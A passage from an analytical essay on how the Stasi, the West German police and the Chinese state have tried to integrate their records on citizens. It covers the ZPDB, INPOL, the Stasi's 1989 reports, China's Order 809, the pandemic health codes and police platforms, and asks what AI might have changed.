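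Bergien warns against taking such figures at face value, because computing departments had to justify their costs and measured their output by quantity, as planned economies did. A total of 100,000 leads doesn't show how many were worth following. He still concludes that both the Stasi and the West German police processed far more information in the 1980s than two decades earlier, even allowing for staff growth, and that this made the Stasi more capable of repression.

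These gains came mostly from speeding up one step, or from one department searching data it already controlled. Bergien found much less evidence of the new knowledge that Bochmann had promised would come from combining different units' information.

### Researchers, couriers and access rights

The ZPDB was short of people who could use it. In March 1983 Bochmann told his superior that a lack of database researchers was restricting its effectiveness to an unacceptable degree. The ministry as a whole was not short of staff, and by the mid-1980s between 15 and 20 percent of the people at its headquarters worked in computing, but it lacked trained intermediaries. They were needed to code each report in an approved vocabulary before it was entered, and to translate officers' questions into searches. The vocabulary kept growing. A bulletin for the Leipzig office, the Bundesarchiv's *Informationsdienst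 Zentrale Personendatenbank (ZPDB) Nr. 1/85* (1985), sets out search terms for categories of people that were about to be added to the database.

Of the Stasi's problems, a language model would have eased the shortage of skilled readers most directly. That would have removed a real limit, but several other delays had nothing to do with the shortage.

One obstacle was the slow transport of queries. Into the late 1980s, the ministry's 218 district offices, its lowest tier, sent their queries about people by courier to the regional administration, and another courier took them on to Berlin. West German police stations and border posts had been linked to a central computer since 1972. The Stasi had a technical excuse at first, because it would not send such data over a line until it could encrypt all of it. According to Bergien, however, it still hesitated after solving the encryption problem.

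Officers also lost time because they had to consult several sources for a complete answer. A Stasi note from Erfurt, also in the Stasi-Mediathek, concerns staff from two outside firms who were coming for the handover of industrial presses. It calls for checks on the visitors with the records department, a section of ZAIG and the main department for the economy, as well as in the central database, the ZPDB.

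The ministry also restricted use of the ZPDB to a very small circle. Under what its officers called the bulkhead principle, after the walls that contain a leak in a ship, an officer was to know only what his own case required. This limited the harm a defector could do, and a database that joined everything would have removed that protection. The ministry therefore used access rights to keep the same separation in the computer that had kept names off the F22 cards.

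Those access rights in turn weakened the database. Suppose an officer files 30 reports a month and needs 20 minutes to prepare each one for entry. He spends ten hours a month feeding a system he may not search, for the benefit of somebody at headquarters. He will probably enter only the obvious cases. Searches then find less, so the few people with access have less reason to rely on them. Officials responsible for the ZPDB often complained about poor "storage discipline". In 1987 one of them reminded his department that entering relevant information was "our duty" and not a matter of discretion.

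AI could weaken one part of this circle. If software took the facts directly from the reports that officers wrote anyway, the ten hours would fall to almost nothing, and officers would no longer need an incentive to do the work. But AI would do little to loosen access rights and might make them stricter, because a system that can find anything in seconds is more dangerous in the wrong hands than a warehouse of cards. Bergien observed a mild form of this reaction in the 1970s and 1980s, when computers gave more people more information and the leadership in each service responded by restricting particular databases to particular groups.

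### The interior ministry's database

Some of the most useful information about ordinary East Germans was held outside the Stasi, by the interior ministry, which ran the People's Police and kept a database of persons, the PDB. The Stasi bulletin *Informationsdienst 1/88* (Bundesarchiv, 1988) covers the PDB's data on people's workplaces, occupations and schooling, and the Bundesarchiv's list of abbreviations shows that the PDB also had codes for court sentences and seamen's papers. Stasi officers had a special form for requesting information from it. In 1989 Bochmann was still lecturing colleagues on how to work with the ZPDB, the PDB and the communist secret services' shared data store as three separate systems.

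Relations between the Stasi and the police were unequal, and the surviving forms suggest supervision more than open rivalry. Working Area I, a special branch of the criminal police, arranged secret meetings with contacts much as the Stasi did. It filled in cards on people for the Stasi's records department and had its own forms for search requests. The Stasi also recorded the branch's meeting places in its index of addresses. Booß reports that the duties of a team of six Stasi officers in Gransee included "securing" the police, which meant watching them.

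The resistance Bergien describes came from inside the Stasi, and he reports no comparable quarrel with the police. This fits the view that agencies share data more easily when one can supervise the other than when two equals have to agree. But these exchanges did not amount to a joint file. The cards that the police had to submit gave the Stasi a name and some details, and a request to the PDB returned only what was asked for. It is hard to tell from the paperwork how much the police left out.

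### The same quarrel in West Germany

Bergien found very similar difficulties in the West German police, which suggests that the Stasi's were not unique to dictatorships.

Horst Herold, who took over the BKA in 1971, was a computer enthusiast and wanted central storage. Police could use his system, INPOL, to search for wanted people from 1972, stolen objects from 1974 and files, through an index, from 1975. The police forces of the federal states fought him over almost every change. Some already had their own systems. The criminal police office in Düsseldorf had spent many millions of marks and had a computing centre with 40 staff posts. Herbert Tolksdorf, who ran data processing at the BKA, recalled that people had put "a lot of work and sweat" into their systems and were now supposed to throw them away.

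In 1975 the interior ministers agreed on a design that guaranteed the autonomy of the state systems. Three years later, with recent left-wing terrorism in mind, they approved a plan for BKA technicians to program the state police's computers, but it was never carried out. The public had begun to worry about police computers by then, but Bergien thinks the states' resistance mattered more. Herold's planned national file of offences and offenders never got beyond the trial stage.

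The West German police and the Stasi also had smaller problems in common. In 1983 a Bremen police employee who had gone over to the Stasi astonished his questioners by telling them that his office still kept all its information from political investigations on paper. Only two people there could use the BKA's database on terrorism. "Otherwise anyone could ask", he explained. In 1989 the BKA's head of data processing admitted that entering data properly almost always took local officers more effort than the occasional answer was worth, and the same could have been said of the Stasi's system.

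Bergien concludes that the very different aims of a democratic police force and a communist secret police only slightly influenced how they computerised. In his account, any large organisation with specialised parts first builds systems that suit those parts.

The similar outcomes may have had different causes, which would weaken the comparison. West Germany's states had a constitutional right to run their own police, and nobody could order them to give it up, whereas Mielke's departments resisted within a strict chain of command. Yet the difference in authority can also support Bergien's case. ZAIG had ministerial orders behind it and, unlike the BKA, could act against unauthorised databases, but it gained surprisingly little from this. Officials on both sides also gave much the same reasons for resisting, namely that the central system did not suit their work and that they already had something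 that did.

The two services differed most in speed. West German police stations could query INPOL directly, and Herold thought in terms of seconds. Arrests and detentions at West German border crossings rose from about 11,700 in 1973 to 19,000 in 1975, after the border guards received terminals, and Bergien accepts that the two are connected. He is more cautious about the overall rise in arrests of wanted people, from 58,000 in 1973 to 130,000 in 1980, because the state police forces also grew, from about 136,000 people in 1970 to 194,000 in 1980.

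Secrecy alone does not explain why the Stasi used couriers, since West Germany's domestic intelligence service also had secrets to keep. In 1973 that service had a backlog of about 40,000 requests for checks on people, but its computers later cut the response time from at least a week to a few seconds. The Stasi was slower partly because its technology lagged and partly because it carried secrecy further than a Western service did. Its reluctance to share a database therefore looks mostly organisational, and much of the delay looks specific to the Stasi. However, West Germany's police faced growing legal limits from the late 1980s as the public debated data protection, a constraint the Stasi did not have.

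### How much the effort achieved

Bergien stresses that computers thoroughly changed the Stasi and made it considerably more efficient, even though the central plans failed. Booß, by contrast, thinks the ministry's basic approach failed, because gathering more information about ever more people did not give it the certainty it sought. In his account, the new information-processing system was repeatedly overloaded well before the final crisis.

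Bergien and Booß disagree partly because they use different measures. Bergien asks how much information the service could process and how fast, while Booß asks whether the processing served its purpose, so both can be right. Booß also proposes a reason why faster processing did not give the service more knowledge, and his material from Gransee allows a rough check of it.

In 1958 the Gransee office had six officers doing secret-police work, and the records show eight checks on individuals. Thirty years later it had posts for 38 people, including drivers and guards, in a district of 43,495 inhabitants. Its card index covered about 22,500 people, some of whom lived elsewhere. In 1988 the office made inquiries about 1,170 people, up from 737 two years earlier. Most of these inquiries were routine security clearances or checks on people who had applied to travel. An officer from another district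 later complained that they had to investigate "every granny who wanted to go over" to the West.

Meanwhile, the more serious work made little progress. In 1988 the office was supposed to open six operational cases, its procedure for grave suspicions, but it opened only one because it did not have enough material for the others. Booß attributes this to the treaties of the 1970s between the two German states. As contact with the West increased, so did the number of people the ministry thought it had to check, and these checks used up the additional capacity.

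The Gransee figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. A rural district may have had few real opponents, and the office claimed to have prevented some offences before they needed a formal case. The figures also show that the investigators were overstretched. Two of them were responsible for the 1,170 inquiries, more than two each per working day, and they needed help from informers and other officers, including at one point the head of a section. By contrast, the office had a team of four for evaluation. Informers supplied 1,068 relevant reports in 1988, so the team as a whole had four or five to deal with per working day, as well as the indexes and material from elsewhere.

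So in this office, at least, the main limit was probably gathering information about people, more than reading what was already on file. Software could have taken over those inquiries only where other offices' records could replace an investigator's visit.

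## Stasi archives: what the ministry knew and what leaders did with it

The Stasi never finished linking its files, but by 1989 it had tens of thousands of officers, a large network of informers and a central office, ZAIG, that turned their material into reports for the party leadership. East Germany still collapsed that autumn. A working central database could have changed the outcome only if it had given the leaders information they lacked and they had acted on it.

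### Staff and informers

Shortly before its end, the ministry had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files before the Bundesarchiv took them over. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that the informer figure comes from the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, who raised the earlier estimate of 174,000. In a talk recorded in the Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland einig Spitzelland* (2010), he gave a ratio of one informer for every 89 inhabitants. That implies a population of about 16.8 million, so about one person in 185 was a full-time employee and about one in 60 was either an employee or an informer. Greitens's ratios are similar.

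Another historian, Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, questioned in 2013 whether two groups belonged in the informer count. The first was mostly people registered as providing a flat for secret meetings, although Stasi officers had often rented the flat themselves. The second was trusted citizens, most of them party members, many of whom talked to the ministry much as any official would.

Researchers then examined samples of the files, and Roger Engelmann wrote up the results in BStU's *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014). Of 502 usable files on secret flats, 245 involved no collaborator. In the other 257, a civilian had agreed to help, but only 71 of those files contained reports to the Stasi. The researchers also read the files of all 144 trusted citizens registered with the Nordhausen district office. Thirteen had left no reports, 51 had reported only on matters at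 work, and 43 had also reported on people they knew outside work.

Engelmann still advised against dropping either group from the total. The sample of flats probably exaggerated the problem, because in the autumn of 1989 officers could easily destroy the files of their real helpers. Even leaving out all 25,730 files on people who supposedly provided flats or houses would only reduce the total to about 163,000, or one informer for every 103 inhabitants. Engelmann saw a more serious problem in the statistic itself. It counts files, and many informers' files lay untouched in steel cabinets for long periods, so nobody knows how many of the 189,000 informers were active.

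In rural Gransee, which Booß studied, the Stasi office had 120 informers, one for every 362 inhabitants, though regional and central departments may have run others there. The 120 informers filed 1,068 relevant reports in 1988, about nine each. So most people in such a district would have had no informer among their close acquaintances.

### From an informer to the Politburo

Suppose that Irena Kos worked in Gransee and an informer at her factory heard about the petition. He would have told one of the local Stasi office's 16 case officers, probably in one of its 45 secret flats. The case officer would have sent a written report to the office's four evaluators, who would have forwarded it to the responsible unit or entered the facts in card indexes and files. The report would have contained only what the informer chose to mention and the officer chose to write down.

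Very few such reports could reach the top as separate items. If all 218 district offices had received as many informers' reports as Gransee, they would have had about 233,000 a year. ZAIG wrote 239 domestic reports for the leadership in 1989, about one for every thousand informers' reports. It could also draw on intercepted letters, tapped telephones and the Western press. If a petition about overtime reached the leadership at all, it would most likely have been as part of a sentence about discontent in the factories.

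Daniela Münkel, who edited a selection of these reports, explains in *Herbst ’89 im Blick der Stasi* (2024) that ZAIG wrote one series, mostly about particular events, for leaders outside the ministry. It wrote another about the public mood, which normally went only to Mielke, his deputies and the heads of the departments concerned. In ordinary times, even the first series went to very few people. Erich Honecker, who led both the party and the state, saw 50 domestic reports in 1989 before he lost power on 18 October. Egon Krenz, the party's secretary for security and then Honecker's successor, received 94.

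ZAIG could also withhold a report it had already written. On 10 October it finished a long account of the mass demonstrations in Leipzig, Dresden and Magdeburg, including the protesters' expectation that the state would now begin the dialogue it had announced. The account was meant for several members of the Politburo, the party's highest committee, but Werner Irmler, the head of ZAIG, had it circulated only inside the ministry. Two mood reports went to eight Politburo members three days later, which was very unusual. Münkel thinks the likely reason was the struggle over Honecker's position.

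It is harder to tell what the recipients did with their copies. Münkel compared the reports with the Politburo's minutes and found one direct reference to a report in 1989, about the opposition's plans for the May local elections. There were four in 1988, and the only one she could trace in 1976 concerned a motorcycle factory that had polluted a river. These counts understate the ministry's influence, because the Politburo often discussed the same events without mentioning a report, and Mielke briefed Honecker in private. Honecker's handwritten marks on his copies prove that he saw them, but not that he took them seriously.

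The information collected by local and district offices was of mixed quality. *The Secret Police and the Revolution*, a study of their files, finds the reports surprisingly honest about the country's problems, with signs of the coming revolution as early as 1987. The Gransee office had less success finding the enemies it was looking for. Most of its operational cases closed because officers could not confirm their suspicions. It conducted four criminal investigations in 1986, two of them against people who had already left the country, and none in 1988.

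Superiors also taught officers how to explain what they found. In August 1989 the Stasi's regional chief told the Gransee staff that NATO, the international conference on human rights and the American president were trying to drag socialist countries back to capitalism. He listed defects at a local animal-feed plant among the security problems. Booß found no record that anyone objected. An officer who had heard this speech could still report accurately that the feed was bad, but he had little reason to blame bad planning.

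### What the ministry reported in 1989

On 30 May ZAIG described the opposition groups and their leading members in detail and judged, correctly, that the groups were still fairly small. Their main success so far had been to prove that the government had falsified the local elections of 7 May. The Stasi knew beforehand that activists planned to observe the count. But Mielke had ordered that outsiders must not notice its countermeasures, which made it impossible to stop the activists in East Berlin, where there were many Western journalists. In Leipzig, which the journalists could not easily see, the Stasi temporarily detained 72 people.

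The crisis came over the summer, when thousands of East Germans tried to reach the West through Hungary and through West German embassies. According to the historian Walter Süß (2009), in the Bundesarchiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, the Politburo first touched on the crisis's internal causes on 5 September. Mielke promised to present them within days. But Honecker was ill, and Günter Mittag, who chaired the meeting in his place, put Mielke off indefinitely and cut the discussion short.

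ZAIG finished its paper four days later. It listed the ban on free travel, shortages, worn-out factories, overbearing managers and propaganda in which nobody recognised the country. It also said that many of those leaving had been active citizens who were not basically hostile but had grown tired and resigned. In earlier years the ministry had blamed Western influence, the example of those who had already left and the mistakes of individual managers. A language model could have drafted such a paper in minutes, but that would not have brought it before the Politburo, because Mittag had already declined to hear it before it was written.

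Mittag told the security services to "close the hole" without annoying the party or the mass of the population. The Stasi checked applicants for travel visas more closely and tried to pick out likely refugees at border crossings. More than 41,000 people still left illegally in September. On 3 October Honecker closed the border with Czechoslovakia, although the ministry had warned about the effect at home. Three days later ZAIG told the ministry's leaders that very large parts of the population thought it would have been better to allow free travel.

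ZAIG reported just as quickly on the opposition. On 19 September it described the founding of several new organisations, including New Forum, which became the best known, and a social democratic party. The Stasi had informers in all of them and had tapped many of their leaders' telephones, so it also knew their plans. Münkel finds that by late October its advice had changed too. In May it had proposed sending reliable party supporters to opposition events to tip the balance. On 30 October it doubted that suppressing New Forum outright would stabilise the country. A week later ZAIG told Krenz that people thought the previous leadership had finally lost their trust, and that even officials and managers were demanding the truth about the economy.

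### Why the ministry did not use force

By then the ministry had let its chance for a crackdown pass. The previous April, Mielke had complained to a visiting deputy head of the KGB that Moscow no longer seemed determined to do whatever it took to keep power. Süß concludes that from then on the Stasi's leaders must have known they could not count on Soviet support if they tried to restore control through harsh repression.

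After the border closure, people whom the guards had turned back fought the police and the Stasi in Dresden in early October. More citizens joined in each day, and the security forces became demoralised. After five days the city's mayor and the regional party chief, Hans Modrow, accepted a peaceful settlement that local clergy had helped to arrange, although the regional Stasi chief opposed it.

On the morning of 8 October Mielke was still demanding that his officers and the police break up all demonstrations, and he had arrest lists updated. That day Krenz and Günter Schabowski, the party chief in East Berlin, began preparing to make Honecker change course. Mielke learned of the plan, and in the afternoon he left the decision about Dresden to Modrow.

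Party, police and Stasi officials in Leipzig had intended to break up the demonstration on 9 October by force, but about 70,000 people came, from every part of society. The local officials would not risk using force without explicit backing from Berlin, and Krenz, who could have given it, was busy with the struggle against Honecker. When the Politburo removed Honecker on 17 October, Mielke said, according to a colleague's notes, "We can't start shooting with tanks." Süß thinks Mielke's decisive fear was that the protests would spread to the factories.

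The security services briefly reconsidered using force at the end of October, and Mielke signed a paper that raised the possibility of a state of emergency. The Politburo postponed the discussion. Krenz was unwilling, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had strongly advised against it.

Uncertainty about who the protesters were or what they wanted did not cause officials to hesitate at any of these points. But officials in Leipzig did not know whether their superiors would support them if people died, and no file contained that information.

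### Two readings of the same reports

Historians disagree about how much the ministry was to blame. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) argues that the Stasi failed to predict the revolution adequately and gave the party a distorted picture of society, which encouraged the leaders to resist reform. On this view, the Stasi shared the party's ideological blind spots and believed even during the revolution that promoting party policy vigorously would end the discontent. Booß found that the ministry's information system was repeatedly overloaded, and notes that more information also makes it harder to find what matters.

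Münkel concludes that the leaders' failure to respond was not due to a lack of information from the Stasi. In November Mielke told parliament that his ministry had reported every shortcoming, large and small, and had made suggestions. Münkel considers both statements largely true.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the two series of reports. Münkel herself notes that in the series for the leadership the ministry mostly blamed Western influence, while the sober accounts of internal causes are mainly in the mood reports, few of which left the ministry before October. The September report on the new opposition groups stressed their contacts with West German politicians and journalists. Reports on the October demonstrations covered the slogans and the course of events, but not what the protests meant for the party's monopoly on power. A Politburo member who read only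 what the ministry sent him would have known the facts quite well but had a poor explanation for them.

This evidence supports part of each reading. The ministry knew more than it told the party, and on 5 September the party rejected the franker account Mielke offered. There is less evidence that the Stasi was overwhelmed by material about the opposition, since it had informers in every new group and the overload in Gransee came mainly from routine checks.

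The ministry wrote most of this evidence itself, which limits what it can prove. By November many officers feared the party would make them scapegoats for the crisis, so they had good reason to record that they had given warning. Münkel also treats the reports partly as political self-reassurance. After the violence in Dresden, for example, ZAIG praised the security forces for their discipline and self-sacrifice. Her case is stronger on the causes of discontent, because the ministry's list matches the one historians have since drawn up from other evidence.

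The records are also incomplete. District offices were destroying files from late October. The Politburo seldom kept a detailed record of its debates. One survives for 5 September, but Schabowski later gave a different account of who criticised what and who ended the discussion. There is usually no record of what Mielke told Honecker in private. Research is also biased, and Gieseke (2010) warns that the way the public deals with this history shapes the questions historians ask. Above all, the files cannot show how much discontent the Stasi missed, or how many people stayed silent because they feared it.

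### What better information could have changed

Joined files might have helped most against the exodus. Software that combined visa applications, records of relatives in the West and factory reports might have stopped some of the 41,000 people who left in September. But according to the Stasi-Mediathek's summary of a 13 September paper, ZAIG found that the mood of those who wanted to leave was essentially the same as everyone else's. If so, a future refugee's file would often have looked like that of a neighbour who came home from holiday. Border guards relying on such files would have had to turn back many ordinary tourists, which Mittag wanted to avoid.

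Joining the files would have added less to what the ministry knew about the organised opposition. The report of 30 May was right that the groups were small, but within four months their size was no longer a guide to how many people would demonstrate. Kuran's theory of preference falsification would predict this, because most of the people on the streets of Leipzig had not been opponents in any sense that a file could record. A model that read private letters and telephone transcripts might have measured the discontent more precisely. But the mood reports had already shown that it was widespread, and the ministry could not tell from this when people would start to act on it.

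Better information can even weaken a ruler. *Dictatorship and Information* (Dimitrov, 2023) compares Bulgaria and China and argues that some dictatorships largely solved the dictator's dilemma. According to a review of the book, *Martin K. Dimitrov. Dictatorship and Information* (Matovski, 2024), the Bulgarian leader Todor Zhivkov knew about popular discontent and a plot against him in his own Politburo, but could not prevent his fall. The plotters found the courage to act only after reading the security service's reports on growing discontent. Dimitrov places Honecker among the well-informed leaders who fell.

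Events in East Berlin followed a similar course, but the reports seem to have mattered less there. On 16 October, the day before the vote against Honecker, Mielke sent Krenz a special report on the public reaction to a Politburo statement, with a note that workers were now involved. Süß reads this partly as an attempt to pressure Krenz, who had long hesitated. But Krenz had started planning Honecker's removal a week earlier, after the Politburo sat in silence while Gorbachev urged it to change direction. The report may have strengthened his resolve, but it did not start the plot. A ruler who gives his colleagues access to a platform that measures discontent would take the same risk as Zhivkov.

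Dimitrov argues that communist governments lasted as long as they kept a social contract in which people complied in return for welfare and rising living standards. In his view, the Eastern European governments failed because surveillance could not make up for their inability to run advanced industrial societies, while China's less sophisticated police state survived because ruling a mostly rural country was easier. If he is right, a system that read every file in East Germany would have given Honecker a more exact description of the country's shortages, but he still could not have afforded to end them.

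Comparing two countries that differ in so many ways cannot settle this. In June 1989 the Chinese leadership sent the army against protesters in Beijing, and by the autumn East Germans feared a "Chinese solution" of their own, according to a Bundesarchiv booklet on the protests. The Chinese party may have survived that year because its leaders could still find people to carry out such an order, whatever the state of its social contract. But Dimitrov's argument also applies to later China, which is no longer mostly rural, and he asks whether a stagnating party there may yet face what its Eastern European counterparts did.

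## China: data-sharing laws, field studies and working platforms

The Chinese government has been ordering its departments to share data for more than ten years. It publishes most of these orders, often with an account of earlier failures, so outsiders can see what data Beijing wants departments to hand over and which failures it still complains about. The orders contain less information about the police, who were building their own systems in the same years. Outsiders know about those systems from scholars, leaks and officials advertising their successes.

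### Ten years of orders

In 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, told government departments to share data as part of a plan to develop big data, according to Chen Jinbo's *政府數據共享活動的結構性治理* ("Structural governance of government data sharing", 2025). In April 2016 a national conference on cybersecurity called for "deep integration of information resources", according to China Brief's *New Rules Advance Data-Based Governance System*. That year the State Council also issued interim rules on data sharing.

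Departments had to know what data existed before they could ask one another for it. A trial guide, gov.cn's *政务信息资源目录编制指南（试行）* (2017), explained how to compile a data catalogue. Each entry describes one dataset, usually with its name, a summary, the department that provides it and its release date. The catalogue holds none of the data, so an official can learn from it that the social insurance office keeps employment histories, but must ask the office whether Irena Kos is in them. A Stasi officer could at least learn from the card index which unit had a file on Kos, though not what was in it.

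In September 2022 the government began to join the catalogues and platforms into one national system. The State Council General Office's plan, *全国一体化政务大数据体系建设指南* (2022), provided for a national platform connected to 32 regional platforms and to those of the ministries. The catalogue already had more than three million entries, and 5,951 government bodies had connected to the national exchange, which had handled more than 400 billion data lookups between systems.

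The General Office acknowledged several faults. Local staff still collected the same facts repeatedly and typed them into several systems. Departments did not know exactly what data they had, and were slow to supply it. Some pairs of departments had built private channels, saying their data was too sensitive for the shared one. Some of the technical standards had been written but not put into practice.

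Another fault was the kind of divided authority Lieberthal described. A county office answers both to the ministry above it and to the county government, and the General Office admitted that nobody had properly settled which of them controlled the office's data. Ministries ran national systems that local offices had to fill in, and localities then struggled to get the data back, so a county could report on its residents for years without being able to search the records.

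The General Office wanted every dataset catalogued by 2025 and departments' needs "generally" met. It forbade departments to refuse legitimate requests without a legal reason, and threatened to withhold approval and operating funds from projects that broke the rules. This was a stronger sanction than ZAIG had against the Stasi's departments, many of which could pay for their own computers.

### Order 809

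The State Council (2025) issued the Regulations on Government Data Sharing as Order 809 in June 2025, and they took effect on 1 August. As an administrative regulation, Order 809 has more legal force than the interim measures and guidelines that came before it.

Under the order, a department must rate each entry in its catalogue as shareable, shareable with conditions or not shareable, as Trivium China's *State Council releases government data sharing regulations* (2025) explains. It can refuse a request but must give its reasons in writing. The state news agency Xinhua (2025) reports that departments must also answer requests within set times and may not invent conditions that obstruct sharing, and that there is a procedure for settling disputes. It also says that higher levels must return the data that lower offices need for their work, and that departments should not, in principle, build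 new exchange systems.

The order also bars a department from collecting data itself if it can do its job with data that another department already has, according to Xinhua's *China unveils new regulations on government data sharing* (2025). Suppose a welfare office needs Kos's address. It used to send her a form. Now it must find the residents' register in the catalogue, apply for access and wait for an answer. If the department that keeps the register refuses, the welfare office can take the written refusal to whoever settles the dispute. Kos has one fewer form to fill in, and the welfare office now depends on the other department.

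The ban on duplicate collection can make data less accurate. Two offices that collect an address separately will sometimes disagree, which exposes a mistake. If only one office collects it, any mistake reaches every office that relies on it. The order therefore includes a procedure for checking and correcting data, and gives the department that leads the collection specific duties. Officials may still not report one another's errors, since the township officials in Zhou's study carefully avoided embarrassing one another.

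In a commentary quoted by China Brief, the Ministry of Justice attributed the problem to departments being unwilling, afraid or unable to share data. These three causes need different remedies. An unwilling department gains nothing by sharing and loses its monopoly. Deadlines and written reasons make refusal more troublesome, but they leave the department in control of its data. A frightened official knows that he will be blamed if data he released is leaked, and that he probably won't be punished for being cautious. The order should reassure him somewhat, because it makes the department that uses the data responsible for keeping it safe.

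A department may be unable to share data because the format is incompatible or because no one on its staff can extract it. AI could help most in these cases. In 2022 the General Office said that inconsistent standards forced users to spend a great deal of labour and money on cleaning and comparing data. A language model can match column names, interpret abbreviations and reconcile formats, so departments may not have to wait for a common standard. Chen Jinbo also blames weak technology, along with the way government is organised and the slow development of the law. AI would remove only the technical obstacle.

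AI also has less linking to do in China than in many other countries. A national identity number makes it easy to match records like Kos's, which are hard to match by name because of her maiden name and misspelled married name. Deng, Demes and Chen describe in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* how the government tied phones and social media accounts to real identities. About 130 million mobile users had not registered by 2015, and the authorities aimed for 100 percent registration by the end of June 2017. Once the phone, the train ticket and the residence record all have the same number, joining them is a simple database operation, and the remaining difficulty is getting the three offices to release the records.

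There is little evidence yet of how departments have applied the order. In August 2026 the National Data Administration said it would hold departments more accountable for developing their data (MLex, *China to unlock government data to fuel AI, emerging industries*, 2026). In October the government founded a state company, the National Data Group. *China's National Data Group 国家数据集团* (Stokols, 2026) describes it as an effort to consolidate fragmented local data exchanges and provincial data companies that some observers thought ineffective. Both moves are meant mainly to supply businesses and AI developers. They suggest that officials were still dissatisfied a year after the order took effect, but neither shows how often departments refuse to share data with each other.

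### Whether the rules cover the police

The regulations define government data as whatever departments collect or produce in their official duties, except state secrets and work secrets (Guangming Daily, *Enabling Government Data to Be Truly Leveraged*, 2025). Work secrets are, broadly, confidential matters that don't qualify as state secrets. The exemption therefore depends on how officials classify the data, not on which department holds it.

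Ordinary police records probably fall under the rules, because in 2022 the General Office named the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, among the departments building national databases on people, companies and other basic subjects. An informer's report on Kos, or an open case file, almost certainly does not fall under them. The police could call it a work secret and leave it out of the catalogue, so no other department would learn that it existed.

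The 2022 guidelines put secret data on a separate internal government network and call for a secure channel to bring in data from the ordinary network. Data may leave the internal network only if it is not secret or officials have removed the secret parts. If the security services use the internal network, as seems likely, they could combine welfare, transport and tax records with their own files, while the welfare office would see none of those files. In East Germany, the People's Police likewise gave the Stasi more information than they received.

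The orders therefore deal mainly with the data of civilian departments. A security service might get the data it wants without using the orders. Deng and colleagues point out that the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 gave the police legal access to user data collected by private companies. So a tax office's refusal to share records with a welfare office is weak evidence of whether the police can read them.

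### Data bureaus and local platforms

By 2022 all 31 provincial-level governments had put a department in charge of government data. These offices, often called big data bureaus, review the catalogue, pool records from other departments and handle requests. They are weak because other departments produce the data. If Lieberthal's account of rank holds for them, a bureau can refuse to approve a badly written catalogue entry, but it needs the backing of the mayor or Party secretary to get data from a department of equal rank. The General Office found that some departments had not named anyone to manage their data. China Policy's *government data sharing administrative regulations* adds that local bureaus cannot build datasets that would be useful at higher levels.

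Some places have gone much further. Guangming Daily reports that Fujian province connected more than 2,000 provincial and city systems to one platform, and describes the integration as essentially complete. The province seems to have become a model for Beijing, since Chen Ronghui, the general manager of the National Data Group, ran Fujian's data company before he joined the national bureau. In Chuzhou, a city in Anhui province, 60 offices have pooled 26 billion records (Xing Can, 2025, *打通壁垒促共享，让政务数据“跑”起来*, "Breaking down barriers to get government data moving"). A man who opened a haulage business there told the newspaper that his permits took a day, and that he had heard they used to take half a month.

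These are official success stories, and most of their figures measure volume, like those of the Stasi's computing departments. A platform can process billions of routine identity checks without anyone combining two departments' records to learn something new. The haulier's permits are better evidence, since several departments had to cooperate to issue them in a day.

In *Information capacity and social order*, Greitens and Huirong Chen examine what such platforms do for social control. They find that integration strengthened the local state by making officials more accountable within the bureaucracy and by making local governments better at getting people to give up a protest or dispute.

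The first effect is that officials find it harder to hide bad news. Suppose the factory officer enters Kos's petition in a platform that the district office and the labour bureau can both see. The entry shows the time and the official responsible. If nobody has dealt with the complaint three weeks later, the district chief can no longer claim that he never heard of it. He could still tell the officer to keep the next petition out of the system, but that would be riskier, because the labour bureau might record it anyway.

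The second effect might involve no force. A township that can see who signed the petition, where they live and which of them have applied for housing could settle with a few of them and leave Kos on her own. This requires having the information in one place while the petition is still small, but not an especially clever system.

These findings support the view that poor integration limited local governments and that software helped. They also fit the expectation that files merge most easily under a single local leader. But the findings cover only local government, so they cannot establish that Beijing learned more. A platform that helps a county settle disputes quietly also helps it keep them out of its reports to the province.

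### The health code

China's largest data-sharing effort came during the pandemic. The health code combined records of test results, vaccinations, quarantine orders and movements from different departments and provinces. By September 2022, according to the General Office, provincial governments had looked up such data more than 300 billion times.

If that figure is part of the 400 billion lookups on the national exchange, about three-quarters of the sharing Beijing could cite concerned the pandemic. Departments that had resisted for years shared data once the whole leadership made it an emergency and every local official's career depended on it, so their earlier failure to share can hardly have been mainly technical. But the pandemic sharing also makes ordinary cooperation look more extensive than it was. The authorities largely abandoned the codes that December, which removed the strongest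 reason to share.

Officials in Henan also used the system for another purpose, turning bank depositors' codes red. Several rural banks had frozen their customers' deposits in April 2022, and that June some of the customers set out for Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. The city's disciplinary authorities later punished five people and reported that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors without authorisation.

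To do this, the officials needed a list of the banks' customers and a way to match it to health records. Under normal rules, the department receiving each request would have had good grounds to refuse. The pandemic command could override the departments, which made the code effective against the virus but also let a handful of people abuse it within days.

The case also shows the limits of such control. Officials had correctly identified the protesters and restricted their movements, but the depositors still wanted their money, and in July hundreds of them protested in Zhengzhou. Men in plain clothes violently broke up the crowd, and within days the authorities announced that they would begin repaying smaller deposits.

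Beijing had its own reason to be displeased, because the misuse angered people across the country and damaged trust in a system on which the government's whole pandemic policy relied. A central government that joins its databases has to worry about everyone who can use them, much as the Stasi worried about defectors, and it may also respond by restricting access.

### Police platforms and Xinjiang

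The police also had an integration gap between their own units. Deng and colleagues describe "synthetic operations centres", which combine the records of police units for cybersecurity, criminal investigation and economic crime with street camera footage and data on internet users. The first opened in Hangzhou in 2013 with help from the technology company Alibaba, and others soon opened across the country. A police chief could order the units to take part, so they did not have to reach an agreement among themselves.

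Jiayuguan, a city of about 300,000 people in Gansu province, gathered some 300 million pieces of data, roughly a thousand for each resident. Between 2017 and 2019 its police reportedly used them to solve more than 460 cases of fraud and theft and arrest more than thirty suspects. This is a useful result for a city of that size, though nobody reported how many of the cases the police would have solved without the data. Victims had also reported these crimes, so the result is weak evidence that a platform can find hidden political opponents. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the official magazine *Beijing Review*, credits AI as a main driver of public safety after criminal cases fell 12.8 percent in 2025, but the fall might have many other causes.

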